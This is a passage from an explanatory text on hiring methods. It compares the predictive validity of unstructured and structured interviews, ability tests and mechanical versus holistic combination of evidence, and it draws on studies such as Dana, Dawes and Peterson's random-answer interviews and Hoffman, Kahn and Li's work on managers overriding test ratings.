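An interview mark depends on the day, the questions and the interviewer's taste as well as on the applicant. McDaniel and colleagues report 41 estimates of agreement between two interviewers who meet the same applicant separately, with an average correlation of .52. The average is .81 when both sit in on the same interview. About 19 percent of the variance in marks therefore comes from interviewers disagreeing about the same conversation, and another 29 percent comes from conversations with the same applicant going differently on different occasions. In the 2018 review of medical admissions, agreement for traditional interviews averaged only .42 across 33 studies.

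When several people interview an applicant separately and the firm averages their marks, one interviewer's bad morning has nothing to do with another's, so these errors partly cancel, as a batter's luck does over a season. For k interviews:

validity of the average = r × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × agreement))

The table uses an agreement of .42. The first column of results starts from the observed average for unstructured interviews in the 1994 data, and the second from the revised average.

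| Separate unstructured interviews | 1994 data, observed | Revised list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .18 | .19 |
| 2 | .21 | .23 |
| 3 | .23 | .24 |
| 4 | .24 | .25 |
| Unlimited | .28 | .29 |
| One structured interview | .24 | .42 |

Schmidt and Zimmerman (2004), in *A counterintuitive hypothesis about employment interview validity and some supporting evidence*, found that the average of three or four independent unstructured interviews predicts job performance as well as one structured interview. The older figures in the first column are consistent with this, but the revised figures in the second are not. On the revised figures, even the average of an unlimited number of unstructured interviews would have a validity of only .29, lower than that of one structured interview. The finding seems to hold only if the gap in validity between the two kinds of interview is as small as the older data suggest.

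Schmidt and Zimmerman tested whether structured interviews predict better than unstructured ones only because their marks contain less random error. The support was mixed. After they removed the effect of random error, the two kinds predicted about equally well in one data set, structured interviews were ahead in another, and unstructured interviews were ahead in two. If the hypothesis were true, a firm could get the same result by averaging marks from several unstructured interviews as by writing better questions. Averaging takes three or four times as many hours of interviewing, though, so writing better questions is usually cheaper.

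Averaging also can't remove an error that all the interviewers share. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) uses a mathematical model, not measured data, to show this for a panel of twelve whose biases correlate .90, perhaps because they had the same training. Averaging their judgements cuts random error to 29 percent of one person's, but it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. The interviewers would agree closely and feel sure of their verdict, but the panel would be almost as biased as any one of them.

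Putting several interviewers in one room probably adds little, because they all see the applicant on the same day and hear the same answers. In the 1994 data, unstructured interviews by a panel had the same observed validity as those by one person, .18. A meta-analysis by Wiesner and Cronshaw (1988) found panels better, at .21 against .11, so the evidence is divided. A firm with three people available would probably gain more from three separate conversations, with each interviewer writing down a rating before talking to the others.

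Asking every applicant the same questions prevents some random error. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested something close to this by randomly assigning 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The applicants were responding to 48 postings for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire, also using a standardised test. Contrary to professional recruiters' forecasts, the AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, 18 percent more people starting work and 17 percent more still there after 30 days. Since starts and retention rose by almost the same proportion, the firm hired more people and they left no sooner. That suggests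 recruiters judged applicants better, or at least more confidently, when the interviews were more uniform. But 30-day retention doesn't measure job performance, and the AI agent differed from the recruiters in more than its consistency. Aka and Palikot (2025), in *Better Together*, found that reports from AI interviews improved forecasts of who would pass a later human interview, especially for junior candidates, whose résumés contain the least information.

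### How often a conversation beats a test

The averages favour the test, but the validity of unstructured interviews varies more from one setting to another. Its standard deviation across settings is .16, around an average of .19. For ability tests in this century's studies it is .11, around an average of .22. If we pick a setting at random, the test is ahead by .03 on average, and that lead has a standard deviation of:

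√(.11² + .16²) = .19

An average lead of .03 is only about .15 of that standard deviation. If the lead follows a bell curve across settings, the conversation would be the better predictor in about 44 percent of them.

This calculation assumes that validity follows a bell curve across settings, that the two validities vary independently, and that researchers corrected both averages in comparable ways. The second assumption matters little here, because the share falls only to 42 percent if the two validities have a correlation of .50 across settings. The third matters more, because the interview studies are mostly older than the test studies. With the revised list's figures for ability tests, an average of .31 and a standard deviation of .14, the share falls to 29 percent.

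The interview is also riskier. On the same assumptions, its validity is zero or below in about 12 percent of settings, compared with about 2 percent for the test. A firm that doesn't know how well either one predicts in its own setting should use the test.

A firm that knows something about whether the test or the interview will predict better for a particular job can do better than always using the test. If it could always tell, the average validity of its choices would be about .28 instead of .22. On the earlier figures for the firm with ten posts, that difference is worth about $1,750 a year for each hire, while always using the test instead of the interview is worth only about $830. Four circumstances make it more likely that the interview will predict better than the test.

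A conversation with an applicant for a call centre job is a small sample of the work. Suppose half the variance in performance there comes from how customers react to the worker, and that a short conversation predicts this half with r = .39, the average for brief clips, and the other half not at all. Its validity for performance as a whole is then √.5 × .39, or .28, which is higher than the recent average for ability tests. In a job where customers' reactions account for only a tenth of the variance, it would be .12. These figures are too high for a single interviewer, since many of the clip studies averaged the ratings of several judges. With r = .30 for one interviewer, the call centre figure drops to .21, about the same as the average for ability tests.

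A test predicts less among people who have already passed a similar one. An interview loses some of its predictive value too, because interviewers partly judge ability. According to Sackett and colleagues, unstructured interview scores correlate .38 with ability test scores. The first round of testing therefore already captures part of what the interview could have revealed, so the interview is not necessarily a better guide than a second test.

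The table shows both validities among the remaining applicants, starting from the recent average for ability tests and from the average in the revised list.

| Applicants who are left | Test averaging .22: test | Interview | Test averaging .31: test | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | .22 | .19 | .31 | .19 |
| Top half on the test | .13 | .15 | .19 | .12 |
| Top tenth on the test | .09 | .13 | .13 | .10 |

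After one round of testing, the conversation predicts better than the ability test if such tests are as weak as recent studies suggest, but the test predicts better even among the top tenth if the revised list is right. All the validities are so low by then that the firm would do better to look for a method that measures something else. A structured interview would be an obvious choice because it has a lower correlation with ability (.30) and higher validity to begin with.

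A manager who has supervised an applicant for a year can give a short, informal opinion that is far more informative than one based on a conversation. Two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate about .60. Suppose the applicant's true performance in the old job correlates .50 with true performance in the new one. The old supervisor's rating would then correlate .60 × .50, or .30, with the new supervisor's, which rises to .39 after the usual correction for error in the new supervisor's ratings. The corrected correlation is higher than the average ability test's and nearly as high as a structured interview's. If the new job is the same as the old one, it could be as high as .77.

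Employers seldom get information this good from outside. In the 1998 list, reference checks had a validity of .26, and Sackett and colleagues didn't revise the figure because the original report gave too little detail to check it. Applicants choose their own referees, and a referee has little to gain from being frank with a stranger. Employers have most reason to trust a short opinion when they are promoting internally or when it comes from someone whose judgement they know.

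A standardised test can be a poor fit for the job. One meta-analysis of job knowledge tests included studies in which the test had little to do with the work, such as a mechanical aptitude test for stenographers. The average observed validity was .22 for all 164 studies and .31 for the 59 with tests written for the job. If the studies were of similar size, the other 105 averaged about .17, or about .22 after correction for rating error. So even knowledge tests that fit the job badly predicted performance about as well as the average unstructured interview, perhaps because they also measure general ability.

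Some personality questionnaires predict less well than an unstructured interview. In Sackett and colleagues' figures, general questionnaires have average validities of .10 for extraversion, .09 for emotional stability and .05 for openness to experience. By the same calculation as before, the interview would predict better than the emotional stability questionnaire in about 71 percent of settings, and better than the openness questionnaire in about 79 percent. General conscientiousness questionnaires average .19, the same as the interview. An employer whose only test is a general measure of openness has good reason to prefer an unstructured interview.

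## What happens when an informal judgement is added to a test score

Most employers use both a test and an informal interview, so they need to know what the interview adds. Its incremental validity is how much it improves the forecast of job performance once the firm has the test score. An interview can predict performance on its own and still add almost nothing to the test, because part of what the interviewer notices is what the test has already measured. Giving the interview too much weight makes the forecast worse.

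### One test and one conversation

Suppose the firm with ten posts gives its 100 applicants an ability test (r = .31) and then talks to each of them (r = .19). The two sets of scores correlate .38, the figure that Sackett and colleagues give for ability tests and unstructured interviews. To combine them, the firm puts both in standard units, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. If a is the weight of the test and b the weight of the conversation, then:

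validity of the total = (.31 × a + .19 × b) ÷ √(a² + b² + 2 × a × b × .38)

With equal weights, the combined validity is .50 ÷ 1.66, or .30, slightly lower than for the test alone. The formulas that combined Anna's two scores give the best weights as .28 for the test and .08 for the conversation, so the conversation should count about three tenths as much as the test. With these weights, the validity is .32.

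The last column of the table again values a standard deviation of yearly output at $16,000.

| How the firm ranks its applicants | Validity | Gain over a lottery, per hire per year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation alone | .19 | $5,250 |
| Test alone | .31 | $8,600 |
| Test and conversation, best weights | .32 | $8,850 |
| Test and conversation, equal weights | .30 | $8,350 |
| Test and conversation, with three times the weight on the conversation | .25 | $6,950 |
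| Test and structured interview, best weights | .46 | $12,800 |

At best, 100 conversations gain the firm about $2,500 a year across its ten hires. At half an hour each, they take 50 hours.

Adding the conversation improves prediction only if it counts less than about three quarters as much as the test. A firm can exceed that weight without noticing. If it marks conversations out of 100 and the marks spread twice as widely as the test scores, adding the raw numbers gives the conversation double weight, and the validity falls to .27. A manager who treats the test as a formality and decides on the impression gives the conversation even more weight.

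All this depends on the test being clearly the better predictor. If the test's validity is only .22, the average in this century's studies, adding the conversation raises validity slightly, to .25 with the best weights, .25 with equal weights and .23 when the conversation counts three times as much as the test.

A structured interview (r = .42, correlating .30 with the test) is a much better second predictor. It raises the combined validity to .46. The weights hardly matter, since equal weights give .45 and weighting the interview three times as heavily as the test gives .46.

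### Interviews with random answers

These calculations assume that the firm fixes the weights beforehand. Most managers combine the evidence in their heads, where the weights are unknown and may change from one applicant to the next. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) tested how holding a conversation affects the forecasts of people who already have good evidence.

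In the first study, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then forecast that student's average grade for one semester. Before forecasting, they learned the student's average grade from earlier semesters, and the experimenters told them that this was the best statistical predictor of grades at the university. Sixty-eight of them also forecast the average grade of a second student they had not met, using only the earlier grades and some background facts.

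Students' earlier grades alone correlated .65 with their later grades. Forecasts made without an interview correlated .61, and forecasts made after one correlated .31. The interviewers knew the earlier grades, and their forecasts would have correlated about twice as strongly with the later grades if they had just copied them.

Dana and colleagues attribute this to dilution. Earlier experiments had found that people rely less on good evidence when they also receive irrelevant details. The figures fit this explanation. Forecasts made after an interview correlated about .58 with earlier grades, which correlated .65 with the actual grades. If the rest of each forecast had been pure noise, the forecasts would have correlated about .58 × .65, or .38, with the actual grades. The real correlation was no higher, so there is no sign that the interviewers learned anything that made up for relying less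 on earlier grades.

The experimenters also tested whether interviewers would notice that an interview was worthless. They assigned the interviewers to three groups. One could ask anything. Another could ask only questions with two possible answers, and got truthful replies. The third also asked two-answer questions, but halfway through, the interviewee secretly began to answer by a rule that had nothing to do with the truth. The answer was yes if the first letters of the question's last two words fell in the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. For example, "Do you take hard classes?" got a yes, and "Do you study every night?" got a no.

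Some interviewees worried that the conversation would break down, but it never did. The last two columns of the table give the interviewers' average agreement with two statements, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 4 (agree).

| Interview | Accuracy of forecasts (r) | "I can infer a lot about this person" | "I got valuable information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any questions, true answers | .29 | 2.80 | 3.12 |
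| Two-answer questions, true answers | .20 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| Two-answer questions, random answers after the break | .42 | 2.85 | 3.31 |

The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. Interviewers who got random answers were as confident as the others and no less accurate. Dana and colleagues use the term sensemaking for the way an interviewer can turn almost any set of answers into a coherent picture of a person, asking follow-up questions until the picture holds together. They describe a woman whose interviewers offered her a job on the spot. One was impressed by how calm she was after arriving 25 minutes late, but she had been given the wrong time and thought she was early. Nobody asked her about it, and the same calm could have been taken for arrogance.

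In the second study, 64 students watched a recorded interview instead of holding one. Their forecasts correlated .28 with the actual grades, against .26 for forecasts without an interview, so the interview made little difference. The experimenters then told them that half of the recordings contained random answers and asked which kind they had seen. Of the 32 who had watched a random interview, 19 thought it was genuine, as did 29 of the 32 who had watched a genuine one. Viewers had some ability to tell the difference, but they usually guessed that the answers were real.

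In the third study, 169 students said which kind of interview they would want if they had to make such a forecast as accurately as possible. Of these, 57 percent preferred a random interview to none.

The evidence that interviews do harm is weaker than the evidence that they don't help. It comes from the first study, where the validity of .65 for earlier grades was based on only seven semester grades from five interviewees. In the second study, with eight different interviewees, the validity of earlier grades was .37. The judges were students with no training in interviewing. Earlier grades were also an unusually strong predictor, because no hiring test has a validity near .65. A manager whose test has a validity of .31 has less good evidence for an interview to dilute.

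Dana and colleagues point out that a validity study of interviewers who have also seen a file or a test score can't show an employer what the interview contributed. This holds whatever the size of the harm. If someone had measured only the forecasts made after interviews, a correlation of .31 would have looked respectable, better than the average unstructured interview in hiring, and the study would not have shown that the same people forecast better without the interview.

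They advise people who make screening decisions not to use unstructured interviews. That seems right for a manager who already has a strong predictor and would combine it with the interview intuitively. But the advice goes beyond the evidence when a firm has a weak test, scores the interview, and gives that score a small fixed weight.

### Formulas against judges

Psychologists have compared fixed rules with human judges since well before the interview experiments. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe holistic combination, which they call clinical, as judgement based on "informal contemplation and, sometimes, discussion with others". Mechanical combination applies the same explicit procedure to every case. The two differ only in how someone combines the information,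 so a rule that adds an interviewer's subjective mark to a test score is mechanical.

Meehl's 1954 book set the conditions for comparing a judge with a formula. Both should use the same information, and the formula should be tested on people other than those used to build it. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and judges did about as well or better in the rest. A formula usually matches the judge at much lower cost, and is quite often more accurate.

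The gap seems to be larger in hiring. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and a formula had forecast the same outcome. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and often had more information than the formula used.

| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate | Judges |
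|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .44 | .40 | .28 |
| Advancement | 5 | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | 6 | .58 | .56 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .47 | .46 | .46 |

Weights fitted to one group of people always look better on that group than on the next, and the strictest estimate allows for this. Under that estimate, the formula loses its lead in predicting advancement and academic outcomes other than grades, but stays well ahead in predicting job performance.

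If half of the firm's 100 applicants would get satisfactory ratings, its ten hires would include about eight satisfactory workers at r = .44, about seven at r = .28, and about five if it chose at random.

The nine samples on job performance vary in quality. One has only 35 people, and its correlation of .78 for the formula is surely too high. In another, the correlations for the formula and the judges come from different reviews. But five of the nine used simple unit weights, so nobody could have fitted the weights to chance. Weighted by sample size, the average correlation in those five is .32 for the formula and .22 for the judges, and the formula did better in all five. The gap is smaller than the headline figures suggest, but I don't see a good way to explain it away.

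Judges predict less accurately than formulas mainly because they are inconsistent. Kuncel and colleagues describe research that splits a judge's forecasts into the part that follows from a steady weighting of the evidence and the part that does not. For example, someone might normally care most about past achievements but let a good interview outweigh them for one candidate. Such departures typically have almost no relation to how people turn out, so they don't usually reflect insight. A formula that applies the judge's usual weighting to every candidate therefore usually predicts better than the judge.

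### Why crude weights do so well

Dawes showed that a formula mostly doesn't need good weights. In studies where judges had forecast an outcome from several scores, he compared the judges with a formula that imitated them, formulas with random weights and a formula with equal weights. He and a colleague drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, requiring only that every predictor count in the right direction. The last column shows the results for weights fitted to the outcome and tested on new cases.

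| What the judges forecast | Judges | Imitation of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades of Illinois students, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

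Formulas with random weights did at least as well as the judges in every row, and formulas with equal weights beat those with fitted weights in three rows out of four.

Different weights produce much the same ranking. Suppose one manager counts the interview twice and the test once, and another does the opposite. If the two scores are unrelated, the managers' totals still correlate .80. If the scores correlate .38, the totals correlate .90. Fitted weights can predict only slightly better than equal weights, and in small samples they lose that advantage by fitting chance variation. Dawes estimates that they become worthwhile at 15 to 20 people per predictor. A typical validity study of 40 to 70 workers could support fitted weights for two to four predictors.

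Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* that equal weights can lower validity when one predictor is strong and the others are weak and overlap with it. The firm's test and conversation illustrate this. An employer in that position should give the weak predictor a small weight or leave it out.

Dawes explains the whole pattern by arguing that people are good at choosing what to look at and coding what they see, but bad at combining the information. He cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. Pathologists rated nine features of each patient's biopsy and then gave an overall rating of how severe the disease was. The overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the same pathologists' ratings of the separate features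 did predict survival, though only modestly, so those ratings contained relevant information that the overall ratings lost.

### What a judge may know that the formula lacks

The best argument for letting a manager overrule the formula is Meehl's own example of the broken leg, a rare but decisive fact that no formula includes. An unstructured interview seems like a good way to find such facts, because the interviewer can ask about things nobody thought to put on a fixed list of questions.

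Meehl answered that if people were good at spotting broken legs, they would beat the formulas overall, and they don't. Dana and colleagues object that this argument treats all mistakes as equally serious. An interviewer might make the ordinary forecasts slightly worse and still be worth having if he caught the one applicant in a hundred who would do great damage.

Whether the interviewer's vetoes are worthwhile depends on his false alarms. Suppose one applicant in 100 has some disqualifying trait, and the interviewer detects it four times in five but also wrongly suspects one in 20 of the others. He then raises about six false alarms for every real discovery. Each false alarm lowers expected output by only about $2,400 a year, because the firm passes over somebody in the top ten and hires the next person in line. His vetoes therefore save the firm money overall if each real discovery saves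 more than about $15,000, which is easily possible for a job with access to cash or dangerous machinery.

The opposite exception costs much more. If the interviewer likes an applicant with an average test score and gives them a post that would have gone to one of the top ten, the firm loses about $8,600 a year in expected output. A firm could therefore sensibly let interviewers veto applicants for a stated reason but not let them hire a favourite over higher scorers.

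A judge may also have ordinary information that the formula lacks. Dawes and colleagues found a few medical studies in which doctors beat a formula, and in those the doctors had examined the patients while the formula had only some recorded measurements. In one, specialists predicted the outcome of critical illness better than a scoring system did, but a later version of the system did better than such judgements. In a business study, the researchers recommended "50% model and 50% manager" because the managers had information that the model lacked. This is itself a fixed rule, which gives equal weight to the model's forecast and the manager's.

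These cases favour collecting the judge's information and combining it with the test score by formula. Dawes and colleagues report that in the few settings where people had been shown a formula's answer and allowed to change it, they did worse than the formula alone. In one experiment, people had to pick baseball's most valuable player in past seasons. The researchers told them, correctly, that the candidate from the higher-placed team had won 70 percent of the time. On average they picked the winner less than 70 percent of the time, and those who knew more about baseball did worse than those who knew less, apparently because they followed this pattern less often.

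The other defence of the conversation is that applicants who have talked to someone at the firm may feel more committed and be more likely to accept an offer. This matters because refusals force a firm further down its list. But a firm can have this benefit without letting the conversation affect the ranking. It could talk to people after it has ranked them, and use the time to answer their questions.

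Managers also want a say in hiring decisions. Meijer and colleagues think the biggest obstacle to mechanical rules is that they make people feel less autonomous and less competent. Even a valid test is a waste of money if managers pay for it and then ignore it. In a 1987 survey that Kuncel and colleagues cite, only 2 percent of the people who assessed individual candidates used purely mechanical methods, while close to half combined mechanical methods with judgement.

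### Managers who overruled the test

Judges in laboratory studies have nothing at stake. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied real managers at 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green (48 percent), yellow (32 percent) or red (20 percent). They encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they liked.

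The main outcome was how long workers stayed, because turnover was the firms' chief problem. Half of the workers who left did so within about 99 days, several weeks of which were training. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25 percent longer.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with those applicants. The average rate was 22 percent, with large differences between managers. If managers made exceptions mainly because they had information that the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

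Managers who more often made exceptions to the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed 6 or 7 percent less time. The test also helped less where exceptions were common, lengthening stays by about a quarter at locations with an average exception rate but by only about a tenth at locations one standard deviation above that.

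Hoffman and colleagues checked whether managers might have made exceptions because that month's green applicants were unusually poor. They looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who got a job there in a later month. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14 percent longer than the red one, and yellows about 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 percent longer, which could be chance. Managers also did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity. In the firms that recorded output per hour, workers hired by managers who made many exceptions produced no more than the others.

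The study did not randomly assign managers to follow or overrule the test. The data also don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants turned the job down. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as posts, where this is less likely.

The findings are about managers as a group, so they don't show that every exception was a mistake. Some managers may have had good private information. The setting was also unfavourable to judgement, because the work was simple and solitary and the recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues mention research in which reviewers' opinions of scientific proposals added information that the applicants' records did not contain. A head of department choosing a close colleague might do better than these recruiters, but would need records to show it, and few managers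 keep them.

### Using a test and a conversation together

The firm would gain far more by replacing the unstructured interview with a structured one than by changing the weight it gives the unstructured interview.

The interviewer should score the conversation before seeing the test result, whatever form the conversation takes. An interviewer who knows that somebody did well on the test will tend to find the answers intelligent, so the mark will repeat information already in the test score. Suppose this raised the correlation between marks and test scores from .38 to .60 while the validity of the marks stayed at .19. The marks would then add nothing to the prediction, even with the best possible weights. McDaniel and colleagues found higher validity where interviewers had definitely not seen any test scores, which is consistent with this argument, though they regard the comparison as tentative.

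The firm should also fix the weight of the informal judgement before it meets any applicants, because someone who sets it afterwards can favour the applicant they liked. For an ability test and an unstructured interview, giving the interview three tenths of the test's weight is about right. If the two scores use different scales, the firm has to convert them to a common scale before combining them, or the more widely spread marks will count for more than it intended.

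Meijer and colleagues describe a compromise for managers who dislike having a total score replace their judgement. The manager rates their overall impression of each applicant on the same five-point scale as the other items, and the firm adds that rating to the total. An applicant with 4 on the ability test, 5 for conscientiousness, 3 for life history and 3 for the interview has a total of 15, and an overall impression of 3 makes it 18. Adding the impression generally doesn't improve the forecast, and it harms it only if the impression gets a high weight. Letting the manager change the final total instead is more popular but probably less accurate.

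A firm can also limit the conversation to the last stage. Kuncel and colleagues suggest screening a large pool mechanically and leaving the final choice to people. If the firm takes the 20 highest scorers on the test and picks ten of them by conversation alone, it gains about $8,150 per hire per year, about $450 less than the $8,600 it would gain from the test alone. Letting impressions outweigh the test across the whole pool costs about $1,650. Limiting the conversation to the last stage also means holding 20 conversations instead of 100, and it leaves the managers with a real decision.

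If managers may still make exceptions, they should record the reason at the time, and the firm should later compare how the people hired as exceptions did with how the applicants they displaced would probably have done. The comparison will be rough, because the firm seldom learns what became of the applicants it passed over. But a manager with 30 recorded exceptions has some evidence about whether the next one is likely to be right.
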